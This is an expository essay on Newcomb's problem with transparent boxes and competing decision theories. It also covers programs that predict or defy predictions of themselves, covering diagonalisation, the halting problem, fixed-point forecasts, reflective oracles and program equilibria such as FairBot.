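The one-boxer takes one box whatever it sees, so the only correct forecast is that it will take one box. A miserly predictor that follows the first rule therefore has to give it the million, which is $999,000 more than a conformist gets from the same predictor. In return, the one-boxer must be willing to leave $1,000 behind when the other box is visibly empty. It never has to do this if the predictor is perfect, but if the predictor sometimes errs, it will occasionally get nothing.

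Gary Drescher's rule leaves the predictor no choice, so the predictor can't steer a conformist in this way. Under this rule, the agent's response to an empty box also doesn't affect whether the predictor fills the box. An agent can therefore plan to take both boxes whenever the million is missing, without putting the million at risk.

### Taking the thousand with the million in view

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes here, as it does when the box is opaque. Taking both gets the agent $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't.

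Evidential decision theory, which favours one box in the standard problem, here recommends taking both, as causal decision theory does. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice can't give it any more evidence about them, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

Functional decision theory treats the output of the agent's procedure on seeing a full box and its output on seeing an empty one as separate variables. An agent that sees the million asks what would follow if the procedure's output for a full box were different. Suppose the predictor follows Gary Drescher's rule and is right 99% of the time. The expected payoffs of the four policies are:

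| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| One-boxer | $990,000 |
| Two-boxer | $11,000 |
| Conformist | $990,010 |
| Rebel | $10,010 |

The functional agent is a conformist. When it sees that both boxes are full and considers taking both, it imagines a world in which the predictor probably foresaw this and left the million out, so it takes one box. If the predictor makes a mistake and shows it an empty box, it takes both, which accounts for the extra $10.

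Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent boxes with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment. Being rescued corresponds to finding a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Many people who would take both boxes think that the traveller should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that intuitions can be worth much when they depend so heavily on how the problem is described.

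They also object that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knew about the blindfold, the agent would be back in the standard problem, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold, it expects $11,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing something true and relevant to its choice.

Dawn Drescher considers whether an evidential agent could solve the problem by committing itself in advance. Before it sees the boxes, it can deposit $1,001, which it gets back only if it takes one box. If both boxes are full, taking both would then leave it with $999,999, a dollar less than taking one. A perfect predictor foresees that the agent will take one box and supplies the million. An agent that doesn't think ahead to its later choice sees no reason to make the deposit, since a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 with or without it. An agent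 that does think ahead expects $1,000,000 if it makes the deposit and $1,000 if it doesn't. Dawn Drescher isn't sure whether a standard evidential agent can think ahead in this way.

Dawn Drescher is more confident in another argument for one-boxing, which resembles Neal's about simulated participants. An agent that sees a full box might be inside the predictor's simulation. If it is, taking one box gains the real agent $999,000, provided the real agent takes one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't. A real agent loses only $1,000 by taking one box, so one-boxing is better on causal grounds whenever the chance of being simulated is above one in a thousand. For a predictor that simulates both a full and an empty box, she puts this chance at two-thirds.

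The post on the erasure framing rejects the idea that the agent could be the simulation. It argues that predicting someone's decision may require simulating only the parts of the mind that make decisions, not everything that makes the person who they are. If so, an agent with any experience of looking at the boxes can conclude that it is real, and causal decision theory again recommends taking both.

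### Judging a policy or judging an act

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls functional decision theory's recommendations in such cases "insane". (Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius used the same word for people who take one box here.) Schwarz's main example is blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on anyone's later behaviour. Under functional decision theory, they should refuse, because a person who refuses is less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the blackmail has already happened, so they can no longer avoid it. He accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

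He also questions the claim that functional agents do better. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. He says the same about agents who see an empty box, but this depends on the rule for filling the box. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares analyse, a functional agent takes both boxes when the million is missing, so a causal agent does no better in that case. Under the first rule, a functional agent may have a reason to take only the empty box, because a policy of always taking one box can force a perfect predictor to supply the million.

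A commenter called artifax replied under Schwarz's essay that a causal agent never sees a full box if the predictor is perfect, so Schwarz's comparison involves an impossible situation. If the predictor is imperfect, artifax added, the situation is possible but rare. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish functional agents often end up richer on average, but thinks a better test is how well a theory does in a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them. He admitted he couldn't prove this test was better.

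The figures for a 99% accurate predictor are compatible with both views. Of every hundred two-boxers, about one finds a full box and leaves with $1,001,000, while the rest get $1,000. Of every hundred conformists, about 99 get $1,000,000. Among agents who find a full box, two-boxers do better than conformists, but very few two-boxers find one. Neal's category predictor produced a similar pattern, although an agent's choice had no effect on which group it was in. If the predictor instead runs the agent's program with a full box as input, a change of policy does affect which group the agent is likely to be in, but a change of mind in front of a full box still doesn't remove the million.

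Greene describes the disagreement as being about what an experiment should vary. If we hold the prediction fixed and vary the act, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory that agents follow and let the predictor respond to each, agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn far more. Greene favours the second experiment for judging whether a way of making decisions is rational. On this view, people who care only about causal effects can still favour one-boxing if they assess the effect of using a theory.

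In the standard problem, one-boxers taunt two-boxers with "why ain'cha rich?", which is the older form of the argument from riches. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Greene objects that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is irrational.

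Lewis conceded that the two sides were at a standoff, because one-boxers could consistently reject his reply. He tried to use the taunt against one-boxers by imagining a predictor that leaves a million only for agents who will make the choice that evidential decision theory counts as irrational. But if agents are convincingly told of this plan, making that choice becomes good news, so evidential decision theory recommends it and the story contradicts itself.

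Transparent boxes avoid the contradiction, because Lewis's proof relies on the choice still being evidence about the million. An evidential agent who sees a full box already knows the money is there and takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty, so evidential agents tend to end up as poor as causal ones. Greene concludes that the taunt can't vindicate evidential decision theory, since someone who follows a third theory can direct it at both kinds of agent.

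An argument from riches needs some limit on which problems count. Schwarz points out that someone might punish agents who follow functional decision theory, and that building such an agent would then be foolish. Greene would exclude this case because the punishment depends on which theory the agent follows, not on what it does or would do. Newcomb's problem passes Greene's test because the predictor responds only to the choice it forecasts.

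Schwarz gives another example, in which nobody punishes the agent. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. The theory therefore tells him to have children, and he has a worse life than a causal agent would. Artifax argued that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned this way and always made the same choice. Schwarz replied that he meant only a probable connection between father and son, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which functional agents do better in this case.

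Demski and Garrabrant support judging policies as wholes with an example in which nobody shows the agent a prediction. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true probability, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

If Alice draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob puts the chance that it is high at one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. To follow this better policy, she must hide a low card even though showing it then would save her 25 cents, much as the functional agent leaves $1,000 in front of a full box.

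This advice follows from updateless decision theory, under which an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to before seeing the card or the boxes. Demski and Garrabrant regard the theory as an elegant answer to a fairly broad class of problems, but it works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. The four policies for two transparent boxes are easy to list in advance, but if an agent can think of new possibilities as it goes along, its earlier self didn't know enough to make all its decisions.

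## An agent that works out the prediction and does the opposite

When both boxes are transparent, the rebel learns the prediction by looking inside them. An agent that has the predictor's program, and enough time to run it, can learn the prediction while the opaque box is still shut. It can then do whatever the predictor didn't expect, which is what Garrabrant meant by diagonalising against a prediction.

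Suppose the predictor is a program that reads an agent's source code and returns either "one box" or "both boxes". The agent is a program too, and it needs only a few lines:

```
agent():
    me = the source code of this program
    if predictor(me) == "one box":
        return "both boxes"
    else:
        return "one box"
```

Suppose also that the predictor always finishes, whatever code it reads. If it returns "one box" for this agent, the agent takes both, and if it returns "both boxes", the agent takes one, so the forecast is wrong either way. The proof doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it covers predictors that use statistics, simulation or logical deduction. A predictor that never finished would avoid the error only by making no forecast, and the agent would wait forever without choosing.

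The line that gives the program its own source code constructs the text instead of storing it. The program could not store its whole text, because a program that contained its whole text plus anything else would have to be longer than itself.

For any program x, let S(x) be the program that runs x with the text of x as its input. The text of S(x) is easy to write out given the text of x. Let m be a program that takes the text of a program x, writes out the text of S(x), runs the predictor on that text, and returns the opposite of the prediction. The agent is S(m), so it runs m on the text of m. This makes m write out the text of S(m), which is the agent's own source code, and return the opposite of what the predictor forecasts for the agent.

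The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable procedure F that takes the text of a program and an input y, there is a program e that returns F(e, y) on every input y. Programmers call this trick quining, and Demski and Garrabrant use it to let the programs for an agent and its surroundings refer to each other.

### What the agent needs

The agent can carry out its plan only if it has time to finish the predictor's whole computation and then take a few steps of its own.

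The predictor also has to commit to a prediction before the agent chooses, and running an exact copy of the agent doesn't remove this difficulty. *Newcomb's Paradox*, a note from the physics research programme Constructor Theory, describes an automaton that faces a version of the problem. A perfect simulation of the automaton must receive the same inputs as the real one, so if the real automaton reads the forecast before choosing, the simulated one must read it too. But the predictor has no forecast to give the simulated automaton until the simulation ends.

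A predictor could make its forecast harder to copy by tossing a coin that the agent can't see. Suppose it forecasts one-boxing with probability r. An agent that runs its own copy of the predictor, with its own coin, and does the opposite of what the copy predicts will take one box with probability 1 − r. The forecast then matches the choice with probability 2r(1 − r), so the predictor is no longer certain to be wrong, but it is right at most half the time, which is no better than a random guess.

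For every predictor that always finishes, there is an agent that defeats it, but no single agent defeats them all. Another predictor could forecast the agent above perfectly by running it to the end, which would take longer than the original predictor took. We could then write a second agent that defies the new predictor, and so on without end.

### The link with the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, compares the proof to the problem of predicting a defiant machine. Turing assumed that a program that could do this, a halting tester, existed, and constructed a second program that consults the tester about itself. The second program loops forever if the tester's answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it won't.

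We can also derive Turing's result from the argument about the two boxes. If we had a halting tester, we could build a predictor that first tests whether an agent finishes. If the agent finishes, the predictor runs it and reports its choice. Otherwise, the predictor returns "one box". This predictor would always finish, and it would be right about every agent that makes a choice. But an agent that runs this predictor and does the opposite also makes a choice, and the predictor is wrong about it. So there can't be a halting tester.

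Without the tester, a predictor can still run any agent and report the result. It will be right about every agent that finishes, but it won't always answer. If the agent consults this predictor, each program waits for the other. So a predictor can't both answer every time and be right about every agent that makes a choice.

### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) applied similar reasoning to people. He imagined a chooser who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. The chooser has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies about the choice. If the information implied that the chooser would pick a particular option, the chooser would work this out and pick another. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain a falsehood or imply no specific prediction.

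People already knew that announcing a forecast can make it fail. Scriven thought his case was more serious because keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Scriven's condition is that the chooser must value proving the predictor wrong more than the difference between the best and worst options. In Newcomb's problem, once the predictor has filled the boxes, the options differ by $1,000, so the agent must value a wrong forecast at more than $1,000. An agent that wants only money doesn't meet this condition. If it works out that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, it knows that the opaque box is empty and takes both, as predicted.

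Scriven compared defiance with choosing at random. A random choice among n options limits the predictor to a success rate of 1/n, so with two boxes the predictor would still be right half the time. A chooser that can work out the forecast and defy it brings this down to zero. But it can't defy two predictors that make opposite forecasts about the boxes, because one of them has to be right. Scriven's general rule is that with n options, a chooser can be sure of defying at most n − 1 predictors.

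Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument has a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time. The predictor needs enough time to finish, because failing for lack of time wouldn't show that the choice was unpredictable in principle. The chooser needs enough time to duplicate the predictor's calculation. But the time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that is enough for both.

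They trace the mistake to an ambiguity about having enough time. A predictor could have enough time to predict any given chooser, and a chooser could have enough time to work out any given predictor's forecast. It doesn't follow that both could have enough time against each other. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser can't find out which prediction to defy, and the forecast is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess.

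Scriven might have answered by giving the chooser unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson object that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could too, and the hidden premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that anyone could do that, even in principle.

The short program supports Lewis and Richardson's reply. It defeats a particular predictor by doing everything that predictor does and a little more, but a predictor with more time can forecast it correctly. They accept that each possible predictor has some chooser it can't predict. Scriven wanted one chooser that no possible predictor could predict, and neither his argument nor the program provides one.

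### Prediction in a deterministic world

The dispute about time disappears if the predictor has to reveal its forecast. The chooser then has nothing to calculate, and even a very simple machine can do the opposite of what was forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green one. The box flashes red if someone feeds in the prediction that it will flash green, and green if the prediction is red. More time and computing power don't help the predictor, because the machine acts only after the prediction arrives.

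This seems to conflict with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time settle everything that happens later. If determinism is true, a being that knew the laws and the whole state of the world should be able to predict the lights. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, respond by distinguishing predictors inside the world from an imaginary observer outside it.

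Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The prediction is correct if P = A. If the action depends on the prediction through some function f, the predictor has to solve P = f(P). The same kind of equation determined whether a visibly full box was consistent. For a defiant machine, as for the rebel, the equation becomes P = not-P, which has no solution.

Everyone may still know what the machine will do. Suppose the predictor outputs 0 whenever it can't solve the equation. The defiant machine will then do 1, and the predictor can work this out, but it can't output 1 because the machine would then do 0. An outside observer can correctly predict 1, since the observer's prediction isn't an event in the machine's world and the machine can't react to it. The machine can't defy that prediction too, because it would have to do the opposite of what it does.

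Rummens and Cuypers also think Lewis and Richardson were wrong to treat the puzzle as one about speed. A very fast predictor might succeed by waiting until the machine no longer had time to react, but this would hardly count as prediction. If the predictor has to reveal its answer at a fixed time before the action, extra speed doesn't help. This argument is convincing for revealed forecasts, but it doesn't extend to Scriven's secret ones, where the chooser still has to finish the predictor's calculation.

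Philosophers disagree about whether the impossibility needs a further explanation. Ismael argues that no being inside the world could know the world's total state, because however many facts the being collected, it couldn't know that there were no others. Relativity adds a second obstacle, because an event in the near future can depend on distant events whose light hasn't yet reached the predictor.

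Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that we can resolve the puzzle without ruling out a perfect predictor. They point out that a person can't coherently say, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs, and because of my prediction you won't." Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible but wants to know why. His explanation is that the laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens, so if a defiant machine lies in a predictor's future, the predictor can't yet know all the laws.

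The program version supports Garrett and Joaquin's position. The predictor has the agent's complete source code, which includes a copy of the predictor's own code, and the rules of computation are known. The predictor lacks no facts about distant events or natural laws, yet its answer is still wrong. Ignorance may be another reason nobody could predict everything, but the impossibility doesn't depend on it.

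### Announcing a probability

A predictor can sometimes avoid the contradiction by announcing a probability instead of a choice. Let q be the announced probability that the agent will take one box, and let f(q) be the probability that it does so after hearing q. The announcement is a fixed point if f(q) = q.

Suppose the agent takes one box with probability f(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q when the predictor announces a probability q that it will. This agent is mildly contrary. It becomes less likely to take one box as the predictor becomes more confident that it will. Setting q = 0.9 − 0.5q gives 1.5q = 0.9, so q = 0.6. If the predictor announces 0.6, the agent takes one box with probability 0.6.

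If the predictor ignored the agent's reaction and announced 0.9, the true probability would be 0.45. If it corrected its announcement to 0.45, the probability would become 0.675. Further corrections would give 0.5625 and then about 0.619, with the distance from 0.6 halving each time.

A more contrary agent might follow f(q) = 1 − q. The only consistent forecast is 0.5, and the predictor has to solve the equation to find it, because repeated correction would go from 0.9 to 0.1 and back to 0.9. The forecast is calibrated, since among many such agents told 0.5, about half take one box, but it doesn't identify which ones. On the measure used earlier for hidden predictions, a full bit of uncertainty about the choice remains.

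The forecast of 0.6 is hardly better, since it leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the choice. A forecast is more useful when the agent reacts less strongly to it. If f(q) = 0.95 − 0.05q, the fixed point is about 0.905, which leaves 0.45 bits.

Scriven thought a chooser could defeat probabilistic forecasts just as easily. If the predictor concludes that the chooser will pick from a certain half of the options r% of the time, the chooser can do so (100 − r)% of the time instead. This is the rule 1 − q again, and a forecast of 50% would still be correct.

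### Continuity and sharp thresholds

A fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement makes only a small change in the agent's behaviour. Because f(q) is a probability, the difference f(q) − q is at least 0 when q = 0 and at most 0 when q = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal 0 for some q from 0 to 1, and at that point f(q) = q.

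A jump in f can remove the fixed point. Suppose the agent takes one box if the forecast q is below 0.5 and both boxes otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 makes the probability of one-boxing 1, and any other forecast makes it 0, so no forecast is correct. The graph of f jumps over the line where f(q) = q without touching it.

Two papers published in 1954 used continuity to argue that social scientists can make correct public predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied a market in which a price forecast affects what suppliers expect, and therefore the price. Herbert Simon studied elections in which polls affect how people vote. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument above to several variables. If the quantities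 have limits and respond continuously to the forecast, at least one possible forecast would still be correct after being made public.

A correct forecast could exist without anyone being able to discover it. Palacio-Vera notes that the market forecaster has to know how the price will respond, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast.

Scriven objected that voters may not respond continuously. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but 10% of the electorate will desert if the forecast shows a win. A forecast above 50% then leads to a vote of 45%, and any other forecast leads to a vote of 55%, so no forecast is correct. If only 3% would desert, a forecast of 52% would come true, so the problem occurs only when the deserters outnumber the candidate's margin above half. A jump at 50% is plausible in an election because that is where the forecast winner changes.

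Later results also limit the optimistic conclusion. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions affect events, but adds that these predictions are often undesirable.

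Perdomo's standard of accuracy must be weaker than an exact match, since no single number is an accurate forecast for the agent with the threshold at 0.5. One weaker standard that can be met is accuracy on average. If the predictor alternates between announcing 0.49 and 0.51, the agent alternates between taking one box and taking both. The average forecast is 0.5 and the agent takes one box half the time, so the forecasts look accurate overall. But the agent takes one box after every forecast of 0.49 and both boxes after every forecast of 0.51.

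Some reactions can help a prediction come true. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even where a private one couldn't be, because people learn from the announcement what to expect of each other.

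### Reflective oracles

The predictor can't announce a consistent number to an agent with a sharp threshold. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed restoring consistency with what they called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to settle itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

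Here, each question has the form "Is the probability that this agent takes one box greater than p?" We assume that the agent always reaches a choice. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever chance of a yes makes its answers consistent with the agent's probability of taking one box.

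Suppose a defiant agent asks the oracle whether its own probability of one-boxing is greater than 0.5, then takes both boxes if the answer is yes and one box if it is no. Let r be the chance that the oracle answers yes, so the agent takes one box with probability 1 − r. If r were below 0.5, this probability would be above 0.5, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making r equal to 1. If r were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making r equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 0.5. The agent's probability of one-boxing is then exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random.

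The oracle's chance of answering yes depends on the threshold. If the agent asks about a threshold of 0.3 and still defies the answer, the probability r of a yes must satisfy 1 − r = 0.3, so r = 0.7. On a graph, the random answers fill the jump in f with a vertical line, which must cross the line f(q) = q. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers jumps filled in this way, and it guarantees that the oracle can answer questions about all such programs consistently at once.

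No ordinary program can do what the oracle does. If one could, we could use it to build a predictor that always finished and was right about every deterministic program that makes a choice, which the diagonal argument rules out. At the threshold, the oracle answers the defiant agent with a coin toss, and the agent does the opposite. This is consistent because the oracle has to be right only about the probability of each choice, not which choice the agent will make.

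### Being able to defy a prediction and doing so

In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said that once an agent can see a prediction of itself, things are "necessarily lossy because you could kind of diagonalize". But being able to defy a prediction doesn't by itself make the loss necessary, because many agents that could defy a prediction don't.

We can change the program at the start of this section so that it returns the predictor's answer instead of the opposite. It still obtains its own source code and runs the predictor to the end, but now the forecast is always right. Another version runs the predictor, ignores the result and takes one box. A predictor can be right about that agent too, and showing the agent the forecast won't change its choice. In both cases, a correct forecast gives the agent's whole choice, even though the agent has run the predictor.

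People also often don't try to prove a correct forecast wrong. In Rummens and Cuypers's example, someone hears a prediction that they will help a neighbour fix a shed. The person could refuse but may see no good reason to, and the prediction comes true because they don't want to refuse.

When a deterministic program complies with a forecast, the claim that it could have defied it must be about a slightly different program or about the program's computing resources, not about what the program will do with that forecast. Unless the agent is a rebel, a predictor that knows its policy can give a complete and correct forecast of its choice.

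An agent that works out the prediction and does the opposite makes the forecast wrong rather than incomplete. If we require the forecast to be correct, it has to leave something out. The agent defies every definite forecast, so the predictor has to give a vaguer one, such as a probability of 0.5 for each choice, or that the agent will take at least one box. Scriven makes a similar point when he says that confidence in a prediction rises as its information content falls.

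Because an agent might defy its forecast, a predictor that doesn't yet know the agent can't guarantee a definite forecast that will be right about every agent able to work it out. If it must reveal something that will stay true however the agent responds, it has to leave open everything the agent could change in response. A forecast for a particular agent need not leave those things open.

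## Programs that simulate each other, and how much fits inside the agent

An agent that doesn't defy its forecast can inspect a complete and correct forecast of its choice, but not a complete forecast of how it will reach that choice. This is Garrabrant's other reason for calling such predictions lossy. In the AXRP interview, he told Filan that the prediction "doesn't fit inside you", because whatever Filan does with it is part of Filan's program trace.

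We can make this exact by counting steps. Suppose a program takes T steps to finish, and that along the way it replays its whole run, carrying out every step again. Each replayed step takes at least one real step, so the replay takes at least T steps. The program must also do something else, such as start the replay or act on the result. If this takes k steps, then

T ≥ T + k,

which is false for any finite T when k is at least 1. A program that tried to replay its whole run would start a replay, in which it would start another replay, and so on, and it would never choose a box. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* makes the same argument about the universe. According to *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), no computer inside the universe could simulate it exactly, because the simulation would have to include the computer, which would be running a simulation of its own.

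A program can replay part of its run. After 10,000 steps, for example, it could replay the first 5,000. But if it makes its choice at its last step, step T, replaying the run up to that choice would take at least T steps, so the program can't find out its choice this way before making it.

An agent can't read a complete trace of its own computation, even if a predictor with a faster machine runs the agent in advance and writes out the trace. The agent would need at least one step to read each entry, and the trace would need further entries to record those steps. The agent could carry an accurate trace without reading it, but then nothing in the trace could influence its choice.

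A forecast that the agent reads in full therefore has to leave out some of the agent's computation, whereas a hidden forecast could include the complete trace. This limit does not affect the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor needs only one bit to decide whether to fill the box.

### Source code and shortcuts

A program can hold its complete source code, as the recursion theorem shows, because source code is usually much shorter than the run it produces. Here is an agent that chooses by adding up the numbers from 1 to n:

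```
agent(n):
    total = 0
    for i from 1 to n:
        total = total + i
    if total is even:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "both boxes"
```

If n is 1,000,000, the agent does a million additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total, 500,000,500,000, with one addition, one multiplication and one division. Predicting the agent's choice takes even less work, because the total is even exactly when n or n + 1 is divisible by 4. Since 1,000,000 is divisible by 4, the total is even and the agent will take one box.

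We could add this check to the start of the program. The agent would then work out that it was going to take one box, run the loop anyway, and take one box. Its trace would contain a correct prediction of its own choice, made about a million steps early.

The prediction contains much less detail than the trace. A program that added the same numbers from n down to 1 would make the same choice, but its running totals would differ. The formula i(i + 1)/2 gives the running total after any round i, but listing all million totals would take about as long as running the loop.

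The shortcut works because a single argument covers every round. If the total after i rounds is i(i + 1)/2, then adding i + 1 makes it (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. Other loops are harder to shorten. Suppose each round squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large number N. Someone who knows the prime factors of N can find the result of a billion rounds with a few thousand multiplications. Without those factors, no publicly known method is much faster than doing all the rounds, so whether an agent can use a shortcut can depend on what it knows.

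No method can shorten every computation. If a method could forecast the output of any program that finishes within T steps, and always did so in far fewer than T steps, a program could run the method on itself and return the opposite of the forecast, all within T steps. The forecast would then be wrong.

If we drop the time limit, Rice's theorem applies. No program can decide, for every program it might read, whether that program's output has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) met this limit in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, where they designed programs that play games against each other. They wanted their programs to detect whether an opponent's output depended on the opponent's private random numbers. No program can always determine this, so theirs check whether the opponent reads those numbers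 at all.

### Two programs that each run the other

Suppose an agent runs the predictor and does whatever the predictor forecasts, while the predictor makes its forecast by running the agent. Either forecast would be correct, since the agent would follow it. But neither program ever reaches a forecast. If the agent takes A steps and the predictor takes P, and each needs at least one step beyond running the other, then A ≥ P + 1 and P ≥ A + 1. Together these give A ≥ A + 2, which no finite number satisfies.

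Most research on this regress concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a simple version in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Whatever the other player does, a player gets $1 more by taking than by giving, but both get $3 if they both give and only $1 if they both take. In the version that most of this research studies, each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's source code.

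This is close to Newcomb's problem with each player as both chooser and predictor. Taking the $1 is like taking the transparent box as well, and giving the $3 is like filling the other player's opaque box. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues also draw this comparison in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They point out that a program might naturally simulate its opponent to see what the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

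A program can avoid the regress by comparing its source code with its opponent's and giving only if the two are identical. Two copies of this program give to each other without simulating anything. But if one copy has an extra space in its code, both take.

The same regress arises in recent work on agents that predict themselves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that treat their own future actions as part of the world they predict. They prove that idealised agents of this kind can predict each other consistently. The proof relies on reflective oracles, which no ordinary program can implement, so it doesn't show how two finite programs could stop simulating each other.

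### Stopping at random

A small change ends the regress. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that gives with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies what the opponent does.

Suppose two of these programs meet, with ε = 5%. The first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on, but each has a 5% chance of stopping. Let L be the expected number of levels, counting the real program as one. There is always one level, and a 95% chance of going on to another program in the same position, so

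L = 1 + 0.95L, which gives L = 20.

Half of all runs end within 14 levels, and about one in 170 goes beyond 100. When a program stops, it gives. Each program above it copies the one it simulates, so the real program always gives too.

The step-counting argument doesn't rule this out, because no run contains a replay of itself. The simulated programs have the same source code as the real ones but use their own random numbers. A run with 20 levels contains a run with 19, which contains one with 18, and so on down to a run with a single level. The real program therefore gets the result of a shorter run than its own.

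The default choice determines the result. If the programs took the $1 whenever they stopped, both players would always take it. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

A player facing this program has a reason to give. An opponent that always takes gets its own $1, plus $3 in the 5% of cases where the program gives without looking, for an average of $1.15. An opponent that always gives gets $3. A smaller ε would lose less to opponents that always take but would need more simulation. At 1%, the expected number of simulation levels is 100.

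With three players, the method usually runs forever if each program simulates both of its opponents whenever it doesn't stop. Each simulation then leads to 1.9 more on average, so the expected number in the tenth generation is above 600, and the chance that the process ever ends is only about 5%. Cooper and colleagues call the result a "hydra of simulations". One of their solutions gives all the players the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation there will be. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so every branch has fewer levels left and the whole tree must end.

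In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that two programs going back and forth many times seemed wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler (software that turns source code into machine instructions) could detect the pattern. It could pick the number of levels at random without running them. It might even determine that copying "give" any number of times still produces "give", so no simulation is needed. This shortcut is like the formula for the sum, since one argument covers every level.

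### Proof instead of simulation

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which gives if it can prove that its opponent will give to it, and otherwise takes. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never gives to an opponent that takes.

Two FairBots both find a proof and give to each other. One might expect both searches to fail, since each program seems to need a proof about the other before it can give. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

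The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for any arithmetical statement P, it can also prove P. Arithmetic can't prove that condition for every P, even though we expect provable statements to be true. If it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

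For two FairBots, let P be the statement "both programs give".

1. If P is provable, then there is a proof that each program gives.
2. Each program gives if there is a proof that the other one does. So if P is provable, both programs give, which means that P is true.
3. Arithmetic can establish both of these steps from the source code. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P. Each program can find a proof that the other gives, so both give.

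This argument uses only the line of code that makes each program give once it has found a proof, and doesn't involve running either program.

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The theorem has a short proof that uses a sentence that refers to itself. Arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs because we can encode each proof as a number (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

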